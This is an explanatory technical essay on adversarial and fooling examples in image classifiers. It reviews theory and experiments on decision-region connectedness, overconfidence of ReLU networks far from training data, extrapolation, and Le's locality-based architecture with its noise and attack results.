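Theory gives some reason to expect adversarial examples at every width. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* reviews proofs that they exist for fully connected ReLU networks with random weights. The earliest shows that networks of constant depth whose layers become narrower have adversarial examples at a distance of about ||x||/√d from an input x, where d is the input dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. For MNIST, where d is 784, this is roughly 1/28 of the image's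 length as a vector. Later work relaxed and then removed the condition on width, and another proof extends the result to convolutional networks of any width. These proofs concern random weights, so they can't replace an experiment on trained networks.

### Removing the hardest training images

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) contains the closest published test of the causal claim. The researchers proposed that a network connects scattered members of a class through "bridges" across areas where its predictions are uncertain, and that adversarial examples lie on these bridges. If so, removing the training images that are hardest to fit should reduce the number of bridges needed.

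To find those images, they trained ten shallow classifiers on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. They removed every training image that all ten consistently misclassified, and trained a deeper network on the rest. For comparison, they trained the same network on the full data set and on a set with the same number of images removed at random. The network trained without the misclassified images was more accurate on adversarial examples and slightly less accurate on unaltered images.

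The random removal shows that a smaller training set doesn't explain the improvement. But Honglin Li and colleagues never located a bridge or measured whether the regions were connected, and they call their evidence indirect. Hard images often resemble another class or have the wrong label. To fit them, a network must bend its boundary towards images of that other class, which makes those images easier to attack whether the bend forms a bridge or an island.

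The group also deliberately chose a weak attack, the one-step fast gradient sign method, because a stronger one might have hidden the differences between networks. A single step can miss adversarial examples that a longer search would find.

When discussing a different hypothesis in the same paper, they argue that a claimed cause needs evidence in both directions: robustness should rise when the cause becomes weaker and fall when it becomes stronger. They tested bridges in only one direction, by removing hard images but never adding any. They also tried to avoid unnecessary bridges by allowing each class several clusters, but the classifier put almost all images of a class into one cluster.

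Another of their experiments suggests that robustness depends on how the data is arranged. They trained ResNet-50 on three data sets with 11 classes each. The classes were bands of brightness filled with random pixels in the first, ordinary ImageNet categories in the second, and photo-editing styles applied to the same picture in the third. The network was most robust on the brightness bands, where images of different classes were far apart compared with images of the same class, and least robust on the styles, where the opposite was often true. A linear classifier can separate the brightness bands, and linear classifiers always have connected regions, so robustness on that data doesn't require disconnected ones.

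### Different inputs with the same features

Some studies start from the network's insensitivity to large changes in its input. Their results are more relevant to the claim that a connected region contains inputs from other classes than to whether the connection causes errors.

In *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*, Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) looked for feature collisions, in which very different images produce the same outputs in a hidden layer. All later layers then also produce the same outputs for both images, so both get the same label with the same confidence.

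ReLU makes collisions easy because a unit outputs zero for every negative input. Suppose that a target image activates N_+ units in a layer with d inputs. Another input collides with it exactly when two conditions hold:

1. Every unit that the target activates receives the same value as before.
2. Every other unit receives zero or less.

The first condition is a set of N_+ linear equations. If N_+ is less than d, their solutions form a flat space of at least d − N_+ dimensions. The second condition restricts this space to an intersection of half-spaces, which leaves a convex set. The inputs to the first hidden layer are pixels, so for that layer this set is a connected part of the input space on which the scores are constant.

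The experiments searched for corners of such sets. Starting from an image, an optimiser kept the target's active units at their original values and pushed one inactive unit as far below zero as possible, while holding the other inactive units near zero. Pushing a different unit gave a different corner.

The MNIST network had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and a test accuracy of 96.64%. For a target image of a 7, the researchers found five corners by starting from the target and five more by starting from another digit. They then generated 2,000 random blends of the corners in each group. The network labelled every blend a 7, with an average confidence reported as 1.0, although the images in the second group clearly weren't 7s. The corners within a group were on average 12–13% as far apart as two random MNIST images.

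For VGG-16 on ImageNet, they searched for collisions in the first fully connected layer. They restricted some searches to images assembled from patches of real photographs, to make the differences easier to see. One search started from an image of a church and produced images whose features matched those of a cleaver. The network labelled all 2,000 blends of these images "cleaver", with an average confidence of 80%. The proof doesn't cover these blends, because a deep layer's colliding set is convex in the previous layer's outputs but not necessarily in pixel space, so the only evidence for the result is the 2,000 samples.

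Ke Li and colleagues trace the collisions to the ReLU architecture and argue that more training data can't generally remove them. But leaky ReLU layers with fewer units than inputs also have collisions, because changing the input in some directions doesn't change their output. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) calls such collisions trivial for continuous inputs, so it studies discrete inputs, where the activation function and the ratio of units to inputs affect how hard collisions are to find. Pixel values in image files are also discrete, so rounding to whole grey levels may destroy an exact collision.

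The network for the rotated digits has no collisions in its hidden layer, because the layer has 784 leaky ReLU units and full rank and so gives a different output for every input. The blue region is still connected, so a region can be connected without feature collisions.

### From a goose to a terrier

Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, developed a method called level set traversal. It starts from a source image, such as a goose, and moves towards a target from another class, such as a Scottish terrier, while the network stays confident that it sees a goose. Each round has four steps:

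1. Compute the direction from the current image to the target.
2. Remove the part of that direction that lies along the gradient of the goose loss, so that a small step hardly changes the confidence.
3. Move 1% of the way along what remains, and add a tiny correction that raises the confidence again.
4. Stop if the confidence has fallen more than 0.2 below that of the source.

The ImageNet experiments used 400 rounds. If the gradient never limited progress toward the target, the remaining distance would shrink to 0.99^400, or about 1.8%, of the original.

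The researchers tested ResNet-50 and the vision transformer DeiT-S, each with ordinary and with adversarial training, on about 1,000 source images with five targets each. They measured each model's confidence in the source class along the straight line from the source image to each final image, and over triangles formed by the source and two final images.

| Network | Difference from target (grey levels out of 255) | Confidence at source | Average confidence along lines | Average confidence over triangles |
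|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.0 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 7.4 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S | 2.8 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarially trained | 11.7 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

For the normally trained ResNet-50, the final image differs from a real terrier photograph by about two grey levels per pixel (root mean square), yet the network still classifies it as a goose with high confidence. Average confidence is also high along the whole line from the goose photograph to this image. Balasubramanian and colleagues describe the region as star-like, with a limb reaching from the source towards every target they tried. This is strong evidence that connected regions include inputs that clearly belong to other classes, and the results for DeiT-S show that the problem isn't limited to convolutional networks.

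The final image, which the method reaches by starting from a goose photograph, is also an adversarial example of a terrier. This shows that a path through the region can lead to an error, but not that the error depends on the path. An ordinary attack can start from the terrier and find a small change that makes the network label it a goose.

The same paper compares the two kinds of adversarial image. For 1,000 pairs of images, the researchers used an ordinary targeted attack on ResNet-50 and drew a straight line from each attacked image to a real image of the predicted class. The median confidence in that class was high at both ends but fell almost to zero in between. The attack therefore doesn't need a straight path of high confidence to succeed. Results from Fawzi's and Vrabel's groups suggest that a bent path may still exist.

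Adversarial training makes networks more resistant to small changes in their input. If larger confident areas made networks vulnerable to such changes, adversarial training should shrink those areas. In ResNet-50, however, the average confidence over the triangles rose from 0.56 to 0.83, while in DeiT-S it fell from 0.68 to 0.59. The triangles differ somewhat between the two versions of each network, because the final images for the adversarially trained networks stay further from their targets. The measurements also cover only confidence in small slices, so they don't show whether the whole region is connected.

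The method relies on useful gradients. If a network has gradient masking, an attack gets poor gradients even though adversarial examples remain, so a failed traversal wouldn't prove that no such path exists.

### Dimension as a rival explanation

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) gives a different explanation for why these regions come so close to images of other classes. It estimates and compares the number of dimensions of two sets, the natural images of a class and the inputs that a network assigns to that class. One estimate, the participation ratio, roughly counts the directions in which a set's points vary substantially. For natural images, it was about 10 per class. For a WideResNet with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack, the inputs that the network assigned to a class had far more dimensions.

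The dimension of a connected subspace could matter because it affects how close the subspace is to a typical point. In a space of d dimensions, a random point at distance R from the origin lies about R√(1 − k/d) from a fixed k-dimensional flat subspace through the origin. For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072, so the distance is about 0.998R when k = 10 and only 0.15R when k = 3,000. Both subspaces are connected, but the larger one is more than six times closer.

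The paper uses a toy model of this general kind to argue that excess dimensions cause fragility. It hypothesises that trained networks can't become both accurate and robust until this excess disappears.

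## Testing predictions far from the training data

Minh Le suspected that fooling examples arise because ReLU outputs keep growing far from the units' boundaries. A 2018 theorem makes a similar idea precise for inputs far from the training data, and it holds whether or not the decision regions are connected.

### Why scores become linear along a ray

An affine function is a linear function plus a constant. If we fix which ReLU units are on and which are off, every layer only multiplies by weights and adds constants, so each class's score is affine:

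f_k(x) = v_k·x + a_k.

The inputs that produce a given on-off pattern form a convex piece of the input space, because each unit restricts them to one side of a hyperplane. A network with N hidden units has at most 2^N patterns. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise affine, meaning it is affine on each of finitely many convex pieces. This is also true with leaky ReLU, convolutions, skip connections and pooling, so the result covers networks such as ResNet-50, which the theorems about connected regions do not cover.

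Now multiply an input x by a growing number t. The points tx form a ray from the origin. A straight line can't leave a convex piece and come back, so the ray crosses each piece at most once. Since there are finitely many pieces, the ray eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, every score changes at a constant rate:

f_k(tx) = t(v_k·x) + a_k.

The argument works equally well for a ray that starts at any other point.

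### Why confidence approaches 100%

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) used this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* to prove a theorem. If no two classes have the same vector v_k on any piece, then for every x outside a set of zero volume, the softmax probability of some class approaches 1 as t grows.

To see why, take the final piece that the ray enters, and let k be the class whose score rises fastest there. Its probability is

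1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(t(v_j − v_k)·x + a_j − a_k)).

If the logit of class k grows strictly faster than that of every other class, each exponent goes to minus infinity, so the sum goes to 0 and the probability goes to 1. Two classes can tie only if (v_k − v_j)·x = 0. Because v_k and v_j differ, such an x lies on a hyperplane. There are finitely many pieces and classes, so there are finitely many of these hyperplanes, and together they have zero volume.

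Suppose there are two classes and the score gap along a ray is 0.5t − 1. The confidence in the first class is 1/(1 + exp(1 − 0.5t)), which is 50% at t = 2, 98.2% at t = 10 and about 99.99% at t = 20. A reject option that requires 99.9% confidence would reject every input up to about t = 15.8 and accept all the more distant ones. Dividing all scores by 10 before softmax, a standard way to reduce overconfidence, only moves this threshold to about t = 140.

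The theorem doesn't determine which class's confidence approaches 100%. If a designer trains an extra class for "none of these", it could be that class.

Some small networks violate the condition, although Hein and colleagues call it very weak and find it hard to imagine a normally trained network doing so. In the narrow ReLU counterexample from earlier, both first-layer units are off whenever both inputs are negative. The scores there are always 0.707 and 0, so in a quarter of all directions confidence stays at 67% however far we go.

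Any network with a single full-rank ReLU layer no wider than its input has some directions in which all its units switch off. With 200 units whose weight vectors are at right angles, these are about one in 2^200 of all directions, so a test would never find them by chance. In the leaky ReLU networks that Theorem 3.10 covers, units never switch off completely, and the condition holds as long as no two classes have identical output weights. One can therefore prove from the architecture that such a network's decision regions are connected and that its confidence approaches 100% along almost every ray.

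In a table of hospital records, one value may be far outside its usual range while the others are normal. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, studied this case by scaling a single feature. They proved that, under mild conditions, confidence and several other common measures of uncertainty settle at a fixed level as the feature grows. The result also holds for ensembles, which average the predictions of several networks. If seven of ten networks give class A a probability near 100% and the other three do the same for class B, the average stays near 70% for A and 30% for B however much further the feature moves.

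### Unbounded regions and connected regions

The proof of the high-confidence theorem does not use connectedness. A network gives labels far from the data because its decision regions are unbounded, whereas connectedness explains why inputs with the same label are joined. Two networks with a single input x show that either property can occur without the other.

In the first example, the score gap in favour of class 1 is |x| − 1, which two ReLU units can compute. The network predicts class 1 when x < −1 or x > 1. This region is disconnected, but both components are unbounded, and the network's confidence in class 1 is 99.99% at x = 10 and x = −10.

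In the second network, the gap is 1 − |x|. The network predicts class 1 only between −1 and 1, so that class's region is connected and bounded, and confidence in class 1 never exceeds 73%. The theorem still applies, but the network assigns all the distant, high-confidence inputs to class 2.

An unbounded region is also not enough for high confidence, because the score gap between the classes has to keep growing. The function max(x + 1, 0) − max(x − 1, 0) − 1 equals x between −1 and 1, stays at −1 below that range, and stays at 1 above it. If this is the score gap, both classes have connected, unbounded regions, but confidence never exceeds 73%. The theorem's condition fails because both scores are constant on the outer pieces.

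Every classifier without a reject option has at least one unbounded region, since a finite number of bounded regions can't fill the whole space. (In narrow networks, as Beise and colleagues proved, every component is unbounded.) High confidence far away is avoidable, though. Hein and colleagues compare ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of terms that fade with distance from the training points x_l:

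f_k(x) = Σ_l α_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from all training points, every score is close to zero, so with m classes each probability is close to 1/m. More precisely, all probabilities are within ε of 1/m once the squared distance to the nearest training point is at least

(1/γ) ln(A / ln(1 + mε)),

where A is the largest value of Σ_l |α_kl − α_jl| for any two classes k and j. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability lies between 9% and 11% beyond a distance of about 2.6. The network still assigns a label to every distant input, but with hardly any confidence.

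### When extrapolation is correct

The piecewise affine argument proves only that scores become linear eventually, and the last change of slope could be very far away. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied how soon this happens in regression, where the network predicts a number instead of a class. Their theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation with infinitely wide layers and infinitely small training steps. For every direction v, there is a constant slope β_v such that

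|(f(tv + hv) − f(tv))/h − β_v| < ε

for every h > 0, once t reaches some multiple of 1/ε. To halve the deviation from a straight line, one has to go about twice as far out.

The experiments used ordinary networks with two or four layers, in more than 2,000 combinations of data and training settings. For each combination, the researchers chose 5,000 random directions and recorded about 100 predictions along each, from the edge of the training range to a point ten times the size of that range beyond it. They fitted a straight line to the predictions. In more than 96% of cases, the line explained over 99% of the variation (an R² above 0.99).

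Xu and colleagues conclude that the networks become linear almost immediately outside the training range. Their test shows that predictions are close to linear over most of the distance, but it is rather lenient about where the linearity begins, because a function whose slope doubles a tenth of the way along would still have an R² of about 0.999.

Linear extrapolation is correct if the true function is linear and the training data are sufficient to determine it. In the same idealised setting, Xu and colleagues proved that a network learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough data and the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In experiments, errors were much larger when the training inputs had one constant coordinate or only positive values in some coordinates. Networks generally failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square root functions.

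Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, describe success in terms of two conditions. Representability means that the architecture can compute the true function exactly, and observability means that the training data determine which of its possible functions is correct. Three functions illustrate them:

- For x², representability fails. A ReLU network trained between −3 and 3 continues with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it predicts about 27 instead of 36.
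- For |x|, both conditions hold if the training range includes the corner at zero, and the network extrapolates with almost no error.
- For a sawtooth with fifty teeth, representability holds, but observability fails if the training data include only three teeth.

They also tested GELU, a smooth activation function common in transformers. GELU networks aren't piecewise affine, but the outputs of 14 of the 15 that they trained on x² still grew without bound in both directions. One of their networks predicted about 1,100 at x = 200, where the correct value is 40,000.

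Rocha and colleagues argue from such cases that a model generalises beyond its training data only if its computation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Small experiments support this proposed criterion, but it is not a theorem.

### What carries over to classification

A ReLU classifier's scores are piecewise affine whatever its training loss, so they also become linear along every ray. The rate that Xu and colleagues proved doesn't automatically apply to other losses, because their proof assumes squared loss.

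Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about diverging predictions to regression networks without normalisation, partly because a softmax probability can't exceed 1. The scores that softmax takes as input still diverge, and so does the cross-entropy loss. In the example with a gap of 0.5t − 1, if the second class is correct, the loss is about 9 at t = 20 and rises by about 0.5 for each unit increase in t.

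Classification is also easier to get right than regression, because the label depends only on which score is highest. Suppose the true rule is that a number belongs to class 1 if x² > 1. A network with the gap |x| − 1 labels every number correctly, although it can't compute x². The criterion of Rocha and colleagues is therefore stricter than correct labels require. But in the final affine piece the classes' scores are straight lines, which cross a limited number of times, so the label eventually stops changing along almost every ray. A ReLU network therefore can't correctly label an endless series of rings with alternating classes.

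High confidence far from the data is therefore not always a mistake. In the x² example, 1,000 does belong to class 1. Rocha and colleagues used the function sin(x² + y²) to distinguish points that are far from the training data from points whose values can't be derived from it. They trained networks on points at distances of 1 to 2.2 from the origin and tested them at distances of 2.2 to 4. Because the function repeats, anyone who has worked out the rule can derive the values at 56.3% of these test points from the training range. These points were further from the training data on average than the rest (1.16 against 0.82), and the predictions of an ensemble of six networks differed more on them. A reject option based on distance or ensemble disagreement would therefore tend to reject the derivable points first. However, rejecting every point would have been sensible for this ensemble, because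 its error was above 4 on both groups and the function's values lie between −1 and 1.

With static there is no such ambiguity, and any confident label for it is a mistake.

The theorem does not extend to networks with layer normalisation, which most transformers use. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales a layer's outputs for each input so that they have the same mean and spread. If the outputs grow in proportion to t, so does the number the network divides them by, and the result approaches a fixed value. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that a single layer normalisation keeps the average prediction of an infinitely wide network bounded everywhere, again for squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime. Without it, some training sets lead to unbounded predictions. In their toy experiments, ordinary ReLU networks continued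 in a straight line outside the training range, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

Bounded scores don't guarantee low confidence, since a gap between scores that levels off at 9 still gives 99.99% confidence. Batch normalisation doesn't bound the scores, since it leaves a trained network piecewise affine.

### Confidence within the range of valid images

Pixel values have a maximum, so you can't scale an image indefinitely. If the maximum is 1 and an image contains a white pixel, multiplying the image by anything above 1 makes it invalid. The last affine piece of a ray may begin well outside the valid range, in which case the theorem doesn't apply to real images.

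Hein and colleagues measured how far from the training data an input had to be before a network became highly confident. They multiplied 10,000 images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until each network was 99.9% confident in its prediction. The last column of the table gives the median factor for four normally trained networks. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Trained on | Confidence on own test images | Confidence on other image sets | Confidence on noise | Noise accepted | Median factor for 99.9% |
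|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% | 49–82% | 46.3% | 0.0% | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 98.0% | 72–73% | 72.0% | 32.5% | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 74–80% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53–59% | 61.4% | 92.8% | 9.9 |

The other columns concern valid images, and the confidences are averages. The researchers made the noise images by generating random pixels or shuffling the pixels of training images, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast to the full range. "Noise accepted" is the share of noise images that pass a confidence threshold set so that 95% of the network's own test images pass. This threshold works perfectly for the MNIST network but is nearly useless for the CIFAR-100 network, even though the CIFAR-100 network is less confident about noise than the SVHN network. Average confidence on noise is therefore hard to interpret without the figures for real images.

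The averages also don't show the worst cases. When Hein and colleagues used an attack to change the noise by up to 0.3 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, average confidence rose to 100% for all four networks, even though the changed images still looked like noise.

In another test, they scaled uniform noise and clipped it back to the valid range. The four networks were more than 95% confident on 98.7% to 99.9% of these images, so networks can be overconfident even where the theorem doesn't apply. But the images may all have been much alike. Multiplying uniform noise by 8.1 and clipping it sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, which gives a nearly white image with darker specks.

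Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found the opposite tendency. On eight data sets of images and text, predictions moved closer to a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. For a classifier, this constant is close to the frequency of each class in the training set, which is about 10% per class for CIFAR-10. In their explanation, a trained layer responds most strongly to patterns common in its training data. Unfamiliar images contain less of these patterns, so the signal weakens from layer to layer until the biases largely determine the output.

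This is compatible with the high-confidence theorem. The theorem concerns inputs scaled up without limit, whereas the images in these experiments were unfamiliar because of rotations, added noise or a different style. If even a small part of the signal survives, scaling the input by a large enough factor makes that part outweigh the biases. Hein and colleagues' figures show the same drift, since all four networks were less confident about noise than about their own test images. But the drift was far from complete, as the CIFAR-10 network's 82.5% confidence on noise is much closer to its confidence on real test images than to 10%. Kang and colleagues also report that adversarial inputs don't follow the pattern.

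### Running the tests

Someone who wants to test a network can combine these methods:

1. Multiply real test inputs from every class by 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to about 1,000. Record the label, the confidence and the gap between the two highest scores. The gap matters because ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a confidence to exactly 100% once the gap exceeds about 17.
2. Add a fixed noise pattern to real inputs and increase its strength. The resulting inputs also lie on a ray, so the theorem applies to them.
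3. Replace the inputs with several kinds of noise and with images from unrelated data sets, all within the valid range.
4. Choose a confidence threshold that accepts 95% of real test inputs, and report how much of the noise and how many of the unrelated images it accepts.
5. Use an attack to raise the confidence on noise, since random samples can miss the worst cases.

For images, it is best to run the first two tests both with and without clipping. The unclipped tests show how the network's scores extrapolate, but only clipped images could reach the network as ordinary image files. For tables of measurements, one can scale each feature separately, as Ulmer and Cinà did. Many image classifiers subtract an average pixel value before the first layer. Multiplying the pixel values after this step increases contrast around a grey image, while multiplying them before it brightens the image, so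 the tester should record which they did.

The scaling test can also show that a real image's component is unbounded, because a ray on which the label never changes is itself a path within the region. For a ReLU network, one can confirm this exactly by checking the label at every point on the ray where a unit switches on or off, and then checking that no other class's score rises faster after the last switch. Two such rays may still lie in different components. In the network with the gap |x| − 1, the rays from x = 2 and x = −2 both stay in class 1, but no path within class 1 joins them. One needs a path search to look for a connection between the distant ends of two rays, just as one does for two photographs.

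## Le's network of units that respond only near the data

Le blamed adversarial examples on connected regions and fooling examples on strong responses far from the data, and he tried to remove both by changing the network's units. He based the new units on fuzzy logic, where a statement can be partly true. AND is the minimum of two truth values, and OR is the maximum. Each unit stands for a proposition such as "this is a bird", which is true of robins, ostriches, penguins and other birds, and false of everything else. The inputs that make it true may form several separate groups, which together fill only a small part of the input space.

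Le started from ordinary ReLU convolutional networks and added his changes one at a time.

### A slower activation function

In Le's view, a unit that represents a proposition should respond more strongly as evidence builds up, but only to a point. The sigmoid does this, but its slope almost vanishes for large inputs, which makes training difficult. His compromise is the rectified logarithm, or ReLog:

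ReLog(z; β) = (1/β) log(β·max(z, 0) + 1).

Here z is the unit's weighted sum plus its bias, and β > 0 sets how strongly the curve bends. As β approaches zero, ReLog approaches ReLU. For positive z, ReLog's slope is 1/(βz + 1). At z = 10 with β = 2, the slope is 0.048, compared with 0.000045 for the sigmoid.

ReLog grows without limit instead of saturating. With β = 2, it outputs 1.5 at z = 10, 2.7 at z = 100 and 3.8 at z = 1,000, and each tenfold increase in z adds about 1.15.

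A ReLog unit is active for exactly the same inputs as a ReLU unit with the same weights, so ReLog alone does not bound or split a region. The proof by Trung Le and Phung for a single narrow ReLU layer also applies to ReLog, because ReLog is a continuous, increasing function of ReLU's output.

ReLog makes confidence grow more slowly. If the score gap between two classes along a ray is t, confidence reaches 99.99% at about t = 9. If the gap is ReLog(t; 2) instead, confidence is 86.5% at t = 20 and reaches 99.99% only at about t = 50 million. It still approaches 100% as t grows, but valid images never lie as far out as t = 50 million.

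### Minimums and maximums of linear functions

The next change replaces the weighted sum itself. A min-max-out unit computes

z = max_i min_j (w_ij·x + b_ij),

where i runs from 1 to m and j from 1 to n. (The printed formula leaves out the constants b_ij.) The minimum is positive only where all n linear functions are positive, which is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. The maximum is positive where at least one of the m minimums is, so the unit accepts a union of m convex pieces.

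These pieces can be separate. The minimum of x_1 − 1 and 3 − x_1 is positive for x_1 between 1 and 3, and the minimum of x_1 + 3 and −1 − x_1 is positive for x_1 between −3 and −1. The maximum of the two minimums is positive in both strips but not in the band between them.

Like the earlier rank-deficient networks, this example depends on parallel boundaries. Le's units used m = 4 and n = 2, so each combined eight linear functions. In the first MNIST layer, each unit takes a 5 by 5 patch of pixels as its 25 inputs. If the eight weight vectors are linearly independent, as they almost always are, some patch gives all eight functions the value 1. That patch lies in all four convex pieces, so a straight line within the accepted region joins it to any other accepted patch. The region is then connected, although the common patch may need pixel values outside the valid range.

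These units also cannot respond only near the data, because enclosing a bounded piece of a 25-dimensional space takes at least 26 half-spaces, and each of Le's pieces had two. Le recognised that the number of linear functions needed grows with the dimension, and he proposed using curved boundaries instead.

### Elliptical units

An elliptical unit adds a squared term for every input:

z = Σ_i w'_i x_i² + Σ_i w_i x_i + b, with every w'_i ≤ 0.

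If every w'_i is strictly negative, completing the square gives

z = C − Σ_i |w'_i|(x_i − c_i)², where c_i = w_i/(2|w'_i|) and C = b + Σ_i w_i²/(4|w'_i|).

When C is positive, the unit is active only inside an ellipsoid centred at c. When C is zero or negative, it is never active. The constraint also allows w'_i = 0, in which case the accepted region may be unbounded.

Le kept the maximum and dropped the minimum, so a unit accepts a union of ellipsoids. In the plane, the maximum of 1 − (x_1 − 2)² − x_2² and 1 − (x_1 + 2)² − x_2² accepts two discs with a gap of 2 between them. The discs stay separate under small changes to the weights, so this kind of disconnection doesn't depend on parallel boundaries.

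In a convolutional network, each unit in the first layer takes input only from its own patch of the image. Along any ray through image space, a patch either stays the same or moves away without limit. If it moves away, its strictly elliptical units eventually switch off. After some distance the first layer's outputs stop changing, and so do all the class scores. The confidence theorem by Hein and colleagues therefore no longer applies.

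Where all first-layer units are off, the scores depend only on the biases of the later layers, so a softmax network gives every such input the same label with the same confidence, which could be 10% or 99%. The ellipsoids could also be larger than the range of valid pixel values, in which case static might never fall outside them.

### A penalty on the bias and a way to say no

Max-fit is an extra term in the training loss that controls how tightly a unit fits the patterns it accepts:

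r = (γ/m) Σ_i |w_i| + γ'b,

where m is now the number of inputs to the unit, and γ and γ' are positive constants. For a linear unit, the distance from x to the boundary is |w·x + b|/||w||, so smaller weights tend to increase the margin around an accepted pattern. A smaller bias moves the boundary towards the pattern and shrinks the accepted half-space. For an elliptical unit, it lowers C and shrinks the ellipsoid.

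The bias term has no minimum, so only the classification loss stops it from decreasing indefinitely. If a unit is off for every training image, that loss gives it no gradient and the penalty keeps lowering its bias, so max-fit can switch the unit off permanently.

The remaining changes concern the output and the training data. Le replaced softmax with an independent sigmoid for each class and trained with binary cross-entropy:

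−Σ_k [y_k log σ(f_k) + (1 − y_k) log(1 − σ(f_k))].

Here σ is the sigmoid, and y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The outputs no longer have to add up to one, so the network can reject an input by giving every class a low value. To train the network to do this, Le overlaid pairs of images from different classes and set every y_k to 0.

These negative examples add loss between the classes, where ordinary training has none. They do little to separate two groups within one class, because a join between two different-looking 5s adds to the loss only if it passes near an overlay of two different digits.

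### Training the curved units

Networks with logarithmic or elliptical units trained badly from a normal start. Their accuracy stayed around chance from the first epochs or dropped sharply midway. Le therefore began with a ReLU network and introduced the curvature gradually. For the elliptical units he used

z = α_t Σ_i w'_i x_i² + α_t γ + Σ_i w_i x_i + b,

where α_t is a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the training step t. The γ in this formula is a separate constant that compensates for the negative squared terms, so that units don't switch off and stop learning. A value of 1 was enough. A similar factor rose from 0 to 1 in front of β in ReLog.

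If training accuracy halved within one epoch, the procedure restored a saved copy of the network and trained it for five more epochs without adding curvature. In the finished MNIST network, the median squared weight was 1.75 times the size of the median linear weight in the first quadratic layer and 10.76 times in the second, so the units had not simply become linear again.

### The noise test

Le tested the networks on 1,000 images of random noise, with uniform pixel values for MNIST and normally distributed ones for CIFAR-10. An answer counted as correct if no class received more than 50% confidence. He trained each MNIST model ten times from different random seeds, and the table gives the mean and standard deviation across those runs. "New architecture" means ReLog, elliptical units, max-out and max-fit.

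| Network | Accuracy on real images | Accuracy on noise | Average confidence on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ReLU baseline | 0.99 | 0.22 ± 0.15 | 0.64 ± 0.08 |
| MNIST, new architecture | 0.99 | 0.81 ± 0.35 | 0.35 ± 0.19 |
| MNIST, ReLU with negative training | 1.00 | 0.27 ± 0.13 | 0.64 ± 0.09 |
| MNIST, all changes | 0.95 | 0.92 ± 0.25 | 0.21 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, ReLU baseline | 0.75 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
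| CIFAR-10, new architecture | 0.77 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| CIFAR-10, all changes | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.64 |

On MNIST, negative training hardly helped the ReLU network, while the new architecture made a large difference even without negative training. This is good evidence that the units matter for this kind of noise. But the results varied greatly between seeds. A standard deviation of 0.35 is close to the largest possible for values between 0 and 1 with a mean of 0.81, so in some runs the network must have accepted most of the noise. For the network with all changes, nine perfect runs and one with an accuracy of 0.2 would produce the reported figures.

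The CIFAR-10 results are much weaker. The new architecture still gave 95% of noise images more than 50% confidence, and adding negative training reduced accuracy on real images to 0.63. The new architecture's average confidence was 0.84 on real images and 0.59 on noise, so a stricter threshold might separate the two better. Le didn't test the attacks described earlier that raise a network's confidence on noise.

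The test measures how far high confidence extends, not whether decision regions are connected. Le's other locality test, which followed the network's confidence along a line from a real image to a noise pattern, doesn't measure connectedness either.

### The attack results

Le used four attacks: the fast gradient method (FGM), the basic iterative method (BIM), the Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) and SPSA. FGM takes one gradient step, while BIM takes several smaller ones. SPSA estimates a direction from the network's outputs at randomly chosen nearby points, without using the network's gradients. BIM ran for 5 iterations, and C&W and SPSA ran for 50.

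The table shows accuracy on attacked MNIST images. Each row adds one change to the row above, except that elliptical units replace the minimum. FGM, BIM and SPSA could alter each pixel by at most 0.3. Le gives no limit for C&W.

| Network | No attack | FGM | C&W | BIM | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU baseline | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| + ReLog | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
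| + maximum of four | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.44 |
| + minimum of two | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.52 |
| + elliptical units | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| + max-fit | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.35 |
| + separate sigmoid outputs | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| + negative examples | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.14 |

Under a second version of FGM, which limited the total length of the change to 2, accuracy was 0.69 for the baseline, 0.92 with the minimum and 0.57 with elliptical units.

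The network that was best at rejecting noise was among the easiest to attack, because the negative examples reduced accuracy under every attack. This fits Le's original view that fooling examples and adversarial examples have different causes.

On CIFAR-10, no version exceeded 0.03 accuracy under BIM or 0.04 under C&W. Accuracy under FGM rose from 0.08 to at most 0.24, and the version that reached 0.24 was less accurate on unaltered images (0.70 compared with 0.75).

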